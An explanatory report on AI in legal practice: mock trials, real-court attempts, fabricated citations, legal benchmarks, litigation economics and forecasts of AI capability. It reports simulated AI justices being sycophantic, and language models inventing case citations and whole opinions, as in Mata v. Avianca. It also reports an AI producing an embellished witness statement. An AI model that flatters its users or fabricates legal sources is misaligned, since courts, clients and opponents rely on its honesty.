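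AI could also play the judges. Zhang and colleagues built simulated justices to help lawyers rehearse, using 62 cases that the Supreme Court heard in the first half of 2024. People often found the simulated questions realistic, and the questions covered most of the legal issues raised in the real hearings. But they were less varied than real ones, and the models were sometimes sycophantic, going along with the speaker when they should have pushed back. In one test for this, an advocate suddenly argued for the other side. An AI advocate with the same weakness might concede its client's case when a judge pressed it firmly, but the study tested AI only as the questioner.

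### Moot courts and mock trials

In the strongest blind test of AI in a simulated court, Damien Charlotin and Niccolò Ridi entered ten AI-written submissions in the Jessup moot court, an international law competition for students. The organisers knew that AI had written them, but the judges did not. According to the abstract reproduced by New Savanna (2025), the AI submissions consistently scored average to superior. Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o wrote them, so newer models would probably do better. However, the comparison was with students, and no AI took part in the spoken rounds.

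In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two AI advocates argued hard legal questions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland before an AI judge, and the researchers varied how good each advocate was. Better advocacy could sway every major model they tested as a judge, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study*. This is a fault only if the judge is responding to better phrasing rather than a better legal argument. The result suggests that if courts adopted AI judges, the quality of a party's AI advocate could decide close cases.

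We have learned less about AI advocates from mock trials. In October 2024, a human lawyer beat an AI in one (Artificial Lawyer, *Lawyer Beats AI In Mock Trial Experiment*, 2024), but the AI systems of that time are now far out of date. Later experiments have mostly used AI as the jury.

In October 2025, law students at the University of North Carolina presented an unscripted robbery trial to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. *UNC Law holds mock AI jury*, from the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media, describes how a librarian transcribed the testimony and arguments as they happened and passed the text to the models. The models then deliberated together and acquitted the defendant, a fictional 17-year-old named Henry Justus. In the real case on which the trial was based, a judge convicted the defendant and, according to UNC School of Law, an appeal court upheld the conviction.

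The different verdicts don't show that the AI jurors were fairer or more gullible than the judge, because the professor who designed the exercise had defended the real teenager, the students' trial differed from the original, and no human jury watched it for comparison. Elliott reports in *Trials with AI "jurors" like ChatGPT, Grok, and Claude* that a professor who observed the trial objected that the models couldn't read body language. Models that receive only a transcript can't, but people are much worse at spotting liars from their manner than they tend to think, so a juror who sees only the words might lose less than the objection implies.

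*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) tested simulated jurors more systematically, using controversial criminal cases and varying the juror's profile and the defendant's background and emotional appeal. The simulated jurors tended to stick to their early impressions, and an emotional statement could hurt the defendant as well as help. Lawyers could use such a jury to rehearse. But the researchers replaced testimony and cross-examination with a single speech by the defendant, and left out the jury's discussion. Surprises happen in those parts of a trial, and no mock trial has yet shown how a current AI advocate would handle them.

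### Three attempts in real courts

The best-known attempts to use AI at real hearings gave it very different jobs:

| | DoNotPay (2023) | Jerome Dewald (2025) | Garfield AI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispute | A speeding ticket in California | An employment dispute in New York | £7,000 in unpaid fees in England |
| The AI's job | Tell the defendant what to say | Deliver a recorded speech as an avatar | Prepare the case for trial |
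| Who would answer the judge | The defendant, repeating the AI's words | Dewald | A barrister |
| What happened | The company called it off | The judge stopped the video within seconds | The client won |

DoNotPay was a startup that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In January 2023 it offered $1 million to anyone who would wear AirPods in the US Supreme Court and repeat whatever its system told them. It also planned to use the system in traffic court that February, where the defendant would wear smart glasses that recorded the hearing and spoke the AI's answers into his ear. NPR's *A robot was scheduled to argue in court* (2023) reports that several state bar associations, which license lawyers, then threatened the company. One raised the possibility of prosecution and prison for practising law without a licence, and the company's founder, Joshua Browder, dropped the plan.

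The bar associations stopped the system before anyone could see it work, and there was little reason to think it would have worked well. The US Federal Trade Commission later charged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" was as good as a human one at preparing documents and giving advice. A final order approved in January 2025 required the company to pay $193,000.

Two months later, Jerome Dewald appeared without a lawyer before a New York appeals court. He had permission to play a video because he tended to mumble and stumble over his words. The video showed a smiling young man who began, "May it please the court". Justice Sallie Manzanet-Daniels asked whether this was his lawyer, and Dewald replied that he had generated the man with AI. She had the video turned off and told him, "I don't appreciate being misled" (Neumeister, 2025, *A man who used an AI avatar in court*).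 Dewald then argued the case himself.

The incident is weak evidence about whether AI can argue, since a recording can't answer questions. It also wasn't a clear refusal to hear AI, because the judge objected that Dewald hadn't told the court what he was going to play.

Garfield AI, which recovers debts of up to £10,000, went much further by leaving the speaking in court to a person. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised it in May 2025, and Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes it as the first firm authorised to provide legal services through AI. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, used it to demand her fees, start the claim and answer the other side's counterclaim. The system also drafted four witness statements and put together the trial documents, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law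 firm*.

*AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that Taquidir paid about £400 for this. At the three-hour hearing on 14 May 2026, a junior barrister, Dominic Li, made the oral submissions and handled cross-examination. The defendant also had solicitors and a barrister, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. In June, the judge awarded Taquidir the full £7,000 and dismissed the counterclaim.

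Garfield's papers were evidently good enough for a small claim against professional opponents, which is impressive at that price. But the case depended on whether the two sides had made an oral agreement and what its terms were. Judges often decide such disputes by which witnesses they believe, and a human questioned the witnesses in this one. The judgment is unreported, so outsiders can't tell how much the papers contributed.

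AI-drafted witness statements also carry a risk that other court documents don't, because a statement is supposed to be the witness's own evidence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for the "most tear-jerking" victim statement it could write. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Nothing suggests that Garfield did anything similar. But as AI gets better at persuasion, it can more easily make a witness sound more certain or upset than they are.

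### Fabricated citations

A language model writes citations the same way it writes everything else, by producing likely text. Case citations follow a strict pattern of names, numbers, court and year, so a model can easily produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that never existed. This process includes no check that the case is real unless the surrounding program looks it up.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a submission that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of such incidents, records a $5,000 penalty owed jointly by the two lawyers and their firm. They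 also had to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell during the year, from 462 to 435 to 376. The fourth quarter had 117 cases with more than five weeks left, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Late discoveries will probably raise the recent figures, but AI use was growing over the same period, so the fall suggests that the error rate per AI-assisted filing dropped considerably. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools.

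His database is a poor measure of how often AI gets the law wrong. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few less certain ones, so it misses errors that nobody noticed. We also can't calculate an error rate from it, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Many of them were probably using ordinary chatbots, so their errors are weak evidence of how a good legal AI system with access to a legal database would perform.

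Professionals still make these mistakes. Bot Mutiny reports that a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Slaughter and May report that Pinsent Masons, a large law firm, misled the High Court by relying on AI search results and then referred itself to its regulator.

Checking a brief against its sources catches the crudest errors. A program can flag citations to cases that don't exist and search a real judgment for a supposed quotation. Checking whether the judgment supports the point is harder, because someone has to read and understand it. A brief that cites only real cases can still be wrong about the law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. After the defendants complained of fabricated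 quotations in a brief, the other side's lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering have had the same problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33%. Some of the wrong answers cited real sources for claims those sources didn't support. The researchers tested the tools in 2024, so current rates are probably much lower, but the finding shows that tools can misrepresent the sources they retrieve.

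Unikowsky argues that fabrication matters less in oral argument, because advocates aren't supposed to bring up new cases at the hearing and a model is good at reporting what is in documents it has just received. He says Claude made nothing up in its answers to the justices because it never had a reason to. This is a good reply for an appeal with honest, complete briefs. A program could enforce the rule against new cases by blocking any case name that isn't in the briefs.

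But that filter would have let through Claude's claim about what Section 1983 "explicitly" does, since the statute was in the briefs. Judges also ask about hypothetical situations and old decisions, which an advocate can't always address from the documents alone. At a trial, much of the material comes from witnesses on the day, so there is no complete file to stay within. A hearing also leaves less time for checking. Models often do better when they can work through a problem first, but a judge won't wait several minutes for each answer.

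### Ability, permission and a judge who will listen

The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, subtitled its *Bar Conference 2026* "AI can write, but it can't stand up in court". "Can't" could mean that AI lacks the ability, that the rules forbid it or that no judge would take it seriously, and better models would remove only the first of these obstacles.

In the United States, people may generally argue their own case, but only a licensed lawyer may argue someone else's, so a court can turn an AI away however well it argues. The rules are looser for an AI that only suggests what a human should say. DoNotPay's glasses ran into bans on recording as well as the licensing laws, but Unikowsky knows of no specific ethics rule against a lawyer using AI during a hearing, and few courts have made their own rules on this. Many hearings now take place by video, where a judge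 can't see what else is on the lawyer's screen. Unikowsky is sure that some badly prepared lawyers already read out an AI's answers.

Even if judges have to let someone speak, they can still give less weight to an argument because AI wrote it. Lawyers gave the same documents lower marks when they thought AI had written them, and judges may do the same. But the judge in Taquidir's case didn't comment on the AI, though Garfield's founder says its name appeared throughout the court papers. Unikowsky thinks judges should treat an AI's arguments exactly like a person's, and that a lawyer's rapport with the judge shouldn't affect the law that everyone else has to live under.

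Unikowsky is right about rapport, but judges also rely on advocates' honesty, and an AI has no licence to lose if it misleads them. A judge is therefore not necessarily prejudiced for giving less weight to an AI's assurance that it has found no decision against its client. Requiring a named lawyer to vouch for what the AI said would reduce the problem, and Unikowsky suggests courts could require one to attend.

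He also proposes a pilot scheme in which a court would let only people without lawyers use AI at oral argument, with an instruction to cite no cases from outside the briefs. The AI would face live questions from judges who have to decide the case, which his own experiment lacked. The scheme is a sensible place to start, because many people without lawyers would otherwise struggle through alone, as Dewald did.

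The court would first have to decide who is bound by the AI's answers. Judges often ask an advocate to concede a point, and a concession can lose the case. A lawyer makes that choice on the client's behalf and is accountable for it. If the AI quickly conceded a good argument, its user might not understand what had happened until the court ruled.

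## Whether AI can out-compete lawyers for legal work

Most legal work never reaches a courtroom, so the person choosing between a lawyer and an AI is usually a client. As of December 2026, an AI can produce most of the content of a demanding legal document for a few dollars, but it usually leaves something out. Whether a client should accept that depends on the price and on how much harm a mistake would do. Licensing rules also limit who may offer clients that choice.

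### Suleyman's 12 to 18 months

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that he expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". TechRadar quotes him naming lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and adding that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. Microsoft is racing to build what he calls "professional-grade" systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Issues 18-Month Warning for Office Workers*.

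*Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) refers in its headline to "all white-collar work", but Suleyman spoke of most tasks. He didn't say whether he meant most by number or by hours worked. "Fully automated" could also mean either that AI can do the work alone or that firms have handed it over to AI.

On the first reading, he will be right if by August 2027 an AI can do more than half of a lawyer's computer work, measured in hours, well enough for a client to accept it without a lawyer's corrections. On the second, law firms must also have stopped using people for that work.

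Ten months into the period, the best models complete well under half of realistic legal tasks when graders mark strictly, but they are improving fast enough that the first reading could still come true. The second would require law firms to reorganise most of their work within eight months, which looks very unlikely.

### Tasks, jobs and clients

Suppose a lawyer spends 40 hours handling the purchase of a small company, including 24 hours reading contracts and drafting. An AI takes over the reading and drafting, and the lawyer spends six hours checking the results. The AI has automated 60% of the work, but the lawyer still handles the purchase, now in 22 hours. The lawyer can therefore handle about 1.8 purchases in the time one used to take. The firm needs fewer lawyers unless clients bring it about 80% more purchases, even though no client has replaced a lawyer with an AI.

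Many lawyers object to measuring their work by the documents they produce. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, quote an attorney who described a good lawyer as a trusted adviser, "not as a producer of documents". This is a good objection to the idea that automating most tasks means automating most lawyers, but it applies less to junior lawyers, who mainly produce documents. A bar association quoted in the same essay worried that AI would displace junior lawyers and that they would lose the routine work through which they learn the job.

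### Tests on realistic work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects. It uses 240 projects that professionals had already finished, mostly for paying clients. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

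In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

That is very fast progress, but the index contains little law. Mazeika and colleagues excluded most legal work because it contained personal information, which left corporate and contract law as one of 23 categories. Many of the other categories involve video, 3D models or design, and some early failures, such as an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes, would be irrelevant to a law firm.

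The index also leaves out ordinary writing jobs, partly because AI could already do many of them, so it may understate what AI can do with text. But it excludes projects that require talking to the client, so it may overstate how much of a lawyer's job AI can do.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI on work tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, and others in the same occupation blindly compared the AI's work with a professional's. At its launch in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons across all occupations. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. But each task came with full instructions.

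Mercor, which recruits professionals to help train AI models, built the APEX tests. The first version, from 2025, included law, banking, consulting and medicine, and GPT-5 led with an average score of 64.2%. *APEX-Agents*, released in January 2026, set longer tasks for agents in corporate law, banking and consulting. The best model at launch, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of them on the first attempt. Both models are now well behind the leaders.

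The most useful test for law is the Legal Agent Benchmark, which Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, released in May 2026. One task is to read the contracts of a company that is up for sale and report which ones the other party could end if the company were sold. Harvey's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes an "all-pass" standard, under which an AI passes a task only if it meets every requirement.

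Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports results from an independent version with 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. In July, Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the individual requirements but passed only 14.2% of the tasks. Each task took about 17 minutes and cost about $19.

The two scores are far apart because small failures add up. If a report had 30 independent requirements and an AI met each one 93.6% of the time, it would meet all 30 in about 14% of reports (0.936³⁰). At 99% per requirement, the figure would be 74%. This estimate is rough because real failures probably cluster in the harder tasks, but it shows how a modest improvement in accuracy could make AI far more useful.

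Newer models do somewhat better. In Vals AI's version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of requirements and passed 27.1% of tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% and passed 16.3%. The two companies run the test differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

| Test | Legal content | What counts as success | Best score and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | One of 23 categories | A client would accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's | 41.3%, November 2026 |
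| GDPval | One of 44 occupations | Experts rate the work as good as a professional's or better | 70.9%, December 2025 |
| APEX | One of four professions | Average score against a checklist | 64.2%, 2025 |
| *APEX-Agents* | One of three professions | The agent completes the task on its first attempt | 24.0%, January 2026 |
| Legal Agent Benchmark, Artificial Analysis | All of it | The work meets every requirement | 14.2%, July 2026 |
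| Legal Agent Benchmark, Vals AI | All of it | The work meets every requirement | 27.1%, late 2026 |

Artificial Analysis gives no human score for comparison, so AI's 27% pass rate doesn't show that it is worse than lawyers at the other 73% of tasks. A busy associate would probably also miss something in many of these reports. In July, Artificial Analysis also used another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to grade the work.

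Invented material now seems to be a smaller problem than omissions, at least for the best systems. On Artificial Analysis' updated version of the test, several OpenAI systems average 0.03 serious fabrications per task, or about one per 33 tasks. Omissions can also be harder to catch. A lawyer can look up a citation that seems wrong, but someone may have to reread all the contracts to find a clause that the AI overlooked.

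### Why cheaper legal work may not mean cheaper lawsuits

Even an AI that passed every task might not save clients much money. Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubted that AI would far outdo trained people at persuasion, make this argument with Justin Curl, a Harvard law student. They argue that clients want briefs and contracts only as a means to win, settle or close a deal. The result of a lawsuit depends on whether one side's lawyers do better than the other's, so if AI makes legal work cheaper, both sides may buy more of it.

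The Tullock contest, a standard economic model, shows how buying more legal work could absorb the whole saving from a lower price. Two parties fight over a sum of money, V. They buy amounts x and y of legal work at a price of c per unit, and the first party's chance of winning is x ÷ (x + y). If each party chooses the amount that serves it best, each buys V ÷ (4c) units and spends V ÷ 4, regardless of the price.

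In a dispute over $100,000, each side therefore spends $25,000. If AI cuts the price of legal work by 90%, each side buys ten times as much, still spends $25,000 and still wins half the time.

In this model, more work always helps. If the court limited each side to the amount it submitted before, each side's bill would fall to $2,500. Courts do impose page limits, as Curl and colleagues acknowledge, and judges can read only so much. At $19 a report, a party would have to commission about 1,300 reports to spend $25,000. In large disputes, the two sides could therefore spend much of the saving on competing with each other, but they are unlikely to spend all of it in every case.

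Curl and colleagues draw their main historical example from discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which the parties must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, but they also created far more of them. Lawyers could raise an opponent's costs by demanding too many documents or burying the useful ones. One lawyers' association estimated that the parties produced over a thousand pages for every page that anyone used at trial. Among very large American companies, average litigation costs in big cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

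These figures fit the argument but are weak evidence for it. The companies may have been fighting over larger sums in 2008, and their costs might have risen even more without computers. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show what digitisation caused.

Contracts can grow in the same way. Between 1996 and 2016, American merger agreements grew from 35 pages to 88. The law professor John Coates attributes much of the growth to new legal risks. If he is right, clients benefited from the extra pages. Negotiation is also less of a contest than a lawsuit, because a well-designed deal can leave both sides better off.

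Judges' time is another limit. If filing a claim costs almost nothing, people will file more of them, and the law professor Yonathan Arbel roughly estimates that litigation will grow two- to fivefold. Courts could let cases wait much longer or leave more decisions to assistants. They could also let AI decide some disputes, but Curl and colleagues want people to remain involved, which they acknowledge is a value judgement.

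Abramowicz (2026) is more optimistic because courts can change their procedures. Judges now dismiss some cases on written filings alone, partly because trials are so expensive. If legal work became cheaper, judges could weigh that cost openly and allow more cases to go to trial. Clients might then pay as much as before but get a proper hearing.

The contest argument is about how much clients spend, so lawyers could lose their jobs even if it is correct. Two companies could spend as much on litigation as ever but pay most of it to AI providers. Lawyers would benefit only if the extra work still needed them, for example because a person had to check each document or decide which of the AI's hundred arguments to use.

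### People without an opponent or a lawyer

Some legal work has no opposing side. A couple who need a simple will are not trying to outspend anyone, so if drafting it becomes cheaper, they can pay less. Curl and colleagues concede this for estate planning, and it probably also applies to registering a company or filling in a routine application.

The argument also assumes that both sides already have lawyers. American debt collectors file millions of lawsuits, and more than 70% of the defendants lose automatically because they never respond, even though many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form for responding, but defendants have to decide whether to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. An AI could explain the word and ask when the debt arose. These defendants have no lawyer, so an AI could help them without being as good as one.

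Curl and colleagues note that the party with higher costs usually has to settle on worse terms. A tool that cuts the weaker party's costs should therefore let that party settle on better terms. AI could make disputes between unequal parties fairer in this way, even if it didn't make disputes between large companies any cheaper.

Licensing rules may keep AI legal tools from the people who need them. American states forbid people without a law licence from applying the law to a particular person's situation, and it is unclear how these rules apply to AI. Upsolve, a charity, wanted to train volunteers to help people with New York's form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. It won a court order protecting them, but an appeal court overturned it in September 2025. LegalZoom, which sells automated legal documents, has faced lawsuits over the same issue since at least 2011. It is still in business,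 so the rules can make cheap legal services riskier and more expensive to offer without stopping them.

Some places are loosening their rules. Arizona now lets people who aren't lawyers own law firms, and the number of businesses authorised under its scheme grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah went further by also allowing some businesses to ask for exemptions from the ban on unlicensed practice. Its regulator received only 20 complaints, but the state's supreme court later tightened entry requirements, and the number of authorised businesses fell from 39 to 11. In England, the regulator has authorised Garfield to recover small debts with AI.

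Serving people who have no lawyer doesn't necessarily take work from lawyers, at least at first. Bibas, a federal appeals judge, wants bar authorities to license more nonlawyer helpers, as medicine does with nurse practitioners. He points out that a cheap service for people who can't afford a lawyer will also attract those who can barely afford one. Lawyers who serve ordinary households could therefore lose clients long before large firms do.

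### What has changed in law firms

Law firms began adopting AI well before it could replace anyone. In the American Bar Association's 2024 technology survey, 30% of respondents said their firms used AI tools, up from 11% a year earlier. A 2025 Thomson Reuters report, described by Angelo, found that lawyers were trying AI on specific tasks such as document review, with only marginal gains in productivity.

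Demand for lawyers showed little sign of falling in that period. About 93% of Americans who graduated from law school in 2024 had jobs ten months later, the highest rate the National Association for Law Placement had recorded. The median partner at a large American firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, 5.1% more than the year before, and some charged over $2,300.

These figures come from a time when AI was much weaker than it is today. They are evidence against the prediction that GPT-4 would quickly eliminate most law firm jobs, but they provide little evidence about the effect of agents that appeared in 2026. High partner fees are also compatible with heavy automation, because a firm could replace junior lawyers with AI and charge more for the partners who supervise it.

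Employers across the American economy attributed about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, according to the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas. That is a small number in a workforce of more than 160 million. It is also unreliable, because some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may stop hiring because of AI without cutting any jobs.

Adoption lags behind ability for several reasons. Curl and colleagues emphasise that firms have to redesign their work and train people to use the tools. Angelo cites a METR study in which software developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks with AI. The study tested tools from early 2025, so the figure is out of date, but it shows that a capable tool can slow people down at first.

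Many law firms bill by the hour. If AI cuts an eight-hour task to two hours at $500 an hour, the firm earns $1,000 instead of $4,000. The firm therefore has little reason to adopt AI quickly unless a competitor offers the lower price or the client demands it.

Clients may adopt AI for legal work without waiting for their law firms to do so. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a version of GPT-6 Astra for law firms and legal technology companies. Two months later, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) invited every company with a ChatGPT Enterprise subscription to request access to an updated version. Many of those companies employ their own lawyers and hire outside firms. If AI lets their own lawyers do more, they can send less work out, and the outside firms would lose business even if no client trusted an AI to work without a lawyer.

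### Price, mistakes and responsibility

A client can sensibly choose an AI that makes more mistakes than a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer charges $3,000 for a job and makes a serious mistake 2% of the time, while an AI service charges $20 and makes one 10% of the time. The AI saves $2,980 but adds eight percentage points of risk, so it is the better deal unless a mistake would cost more than $2,980 ÷ 0.08, or about $37,000. On these numbers, the AI is the better choice for a tenant trying to recover a $2,000 deposit, but not for a company signing a million-dollar contract.

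In this way, lawyers could lose work to AI before AI surpasses them in quality, starting with the smallest matters. The real error rates are unknown and vary with the task, but the price gap in the example is realistic. Claude Fable 5 cost $19 per task, which would have bought about 65 seconds of the median large-firm partner's time in 2024.

Lawyers could also keep work after AI has overtaken them, partly because clients find it hard to judge legal work, even after it's done. A client who wins can't easily tell whether the lawyer was good or the case was strong, so many rely on signs such as a well-known firm or law school. A new AI service has no such reputation, and clients might not notice that its work is better. The same problem could help a bad AI service, though, because its clients might not notice what it missed.

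Licensing rules are a stronger protection for lawyers, since a client can't hire an AI that nobody may legally offer. They give less protection when companies use AI for their own legal work, such as reviewing contracts, because this needs no permission. A business that advises the public needs a licence or an interpretation of the law that allows it.

Clients also want someone to hold responsible. If a lawyer makes a careless mistake, the firm's insurance can usually compensate the client. But an AI provider could buy insurance too, and if its system made fewer mistakes than lawyers, insurers would eventually have reason to charge it less. The wish to hold someone responsible therefore gives lawyers an advantage mainly while insurers lack the data to price the risk of AI mistakes, or while providers refuse to accept liability.

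For valuable work, the best service a lawyer can offer is checking what the AI produces. Suppose the AI improves until it makes a serious mistake only 1% of the time, and a lawyer who charges $500 for a review catches half of those mistakes. The review then prevents a serious mistake 0.5% of the time, so it is worth buying whenever a mistake would cost more than $100,000 ($500 ÷ 0.005). If the lawyer catches only one mistake in ten, the threshold rises to $500,000. If the lawyer catches none, the client would be buying only a signature and the ability to hold someone liable.

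## What people expect in the next few years and in the long run

How long it will be worth paying a lawyer to check an AI's work depends on how fast AI improves, and forecasts of that differ by decades. Several people who follow AI progress closely now expect it to beat the best human experts before 2030. The latest large panel of experts puts a similar event around the middle of the century. Forecasters do disagree about the speed of progress, but the gap also exists partly because forecasts describe different events or give a year without a probability.

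### How to read a forecast

A forecast needs an event, a probability and a year. "AI will beat lawyers by 2030" gives a year but doesn't specify which work, which lawyers, or how likely the speaker thinks this is.

Suppose two people forecast when an AI will first out-talk the best appeal lawyers before a judge. These numbers are only an illustration:

| Chance that it happens by the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
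|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 5% |
| 2032 | 60% | 30% |
| 2045 | 80% | 80% |

A's probability rises by 20 points between 2028 and 2032, or about 5 points a year, so it reaches 50% around 2030, which is A's median. B's median, calculated the same way, is about 2037. Both give a 20% chance that it happens after 2045 or never.

Forecasters A and B both think AI probably won't outperform human professionals in argument and legal reasoning by 2028, but probably will by 2045. They disagree about the years in between, which a newspaper would probably report as A predicting 2030 and B predicting 2037. Their disagreement matters a great deal to someone who starts law school in 2027 and graduates in 2030, but very little to someone who wonders whether courts will always need human advocates.

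The most likely single year can also come well before the median. At the end of 2026, A gives 2027 and 2028 about 20% each, and each of the next four years about 5%. If A wrote a story about the most likely future, the breakthrough would come in 2027 or 2028. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was such a story. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario described its authors' most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median.

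A gave a 60% chance that 2028 would end without the breakthrough, so A won't have been wrong if that happens. Forecasters like A can be graded by collecting many of their forecasts and checking whether events they gave a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time.

### The dates people give now

The AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. In it, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. They mean an AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than give it up and employ the best human researchers in the world. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI" will arrive before 2028.

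Lifland and colleagues describe top-expert-dominating AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. These descriptions could differ greatly for a trial lawyer's work. An AI that beat the best lawyers at everything except cross-examination might meet the second description but couldn't automate all of that work.

Other forecasters give dates for a range of events. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Digg reported the same month that Shane Legg now gives minimal AGI a 65% chance before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists more people who have recently revised their dates, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the forecasts by Sam Altman and by Dario Amodei, the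 chief executive of Anthropic, in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*. Lichtenberg (2026) covered Geoffrey Hinton's forecast, which he made at a conference in New York, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. The only forecast specifically about law is the headline of Taddia's *Tech Specialist Warns AGI Could Upend Legal Work By 2035* (2026).

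| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Year and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 or earlier | AI beats people at almost everything | 2027, no probability |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
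| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, no probability |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has all human cognitive capabilities | Two to three years, no probability |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030, no probability |
| Sam Altman | September 2025 | AI does things that people can't | By 2030; he would be "very surprised" otherwise |
| A legal technology specialist | May 2026 | AGI upends legal work | "Could" happen by 2035 |
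| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2026 | AI outstrips the best mathematicians | Within a decade, no probability |
| Geoffrey Hinton | May 2026 | AI closes the gap with Einstein | Perhaps within 20 years |

Legg and the AI Futures Project both give roughly even or better odds of a major AI milestone before 2028, but their milestones differ. An AI could reach Legg's minimal AGI without being able to do a lawyer's job, while the AI Futures Project's milestone requires it to beat the best lawyers at nearly everything they do. Any AI that met the harder standard would also meet Legg's, so his estimate for the harder one can't consistently be above the 65% he gives minimal AGI, and is probably much lower.

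Altman's forecast is much weaker than the headline Fortune gave it. He told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". A model could meet that description in mathematics and still argue a case less well than a good barrister. Fortune ran the story in June 2026, but according to a note at the end, the original version appeared in September 2025, so the forecast can't reflect anything Altman learned in the nine months between.

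The 2035 date for law is the hardest to use because "could" is compatible with a probability of 5% or 95%. Cheap document drafting could also disrupt legal work long before any AI could win a trial.

Some experts doubt that progress will continue at this pace. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) covers the latest report from a Stanford University project that periodically assesses the state of AI. The experts who wrote that report think that scaling, the practice of improving AI by building larger systems, is hitting limits.

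### How the claims change with distance

Forecasts for the next few years mostly concern specific tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US government's list of what each occupation does. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will have success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

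The standard for success was "minimally sufficient quality", which is far below outperforming a professional. The rate is also for one task at a time, and failures add up, as they do in the Legal Agent Benchmark. An AI with an 88% success rate would complete ten independent tasks without a failure 28% of the time, and one with a 97% rate would do so 74% of the time. So even at the optimistic end of the range, somebody should check the AI's work. Mustafa Suleyman's prediction for 2027 is also about tasks, but it is bolder because he expects AI to do most professional tasks at a human level.

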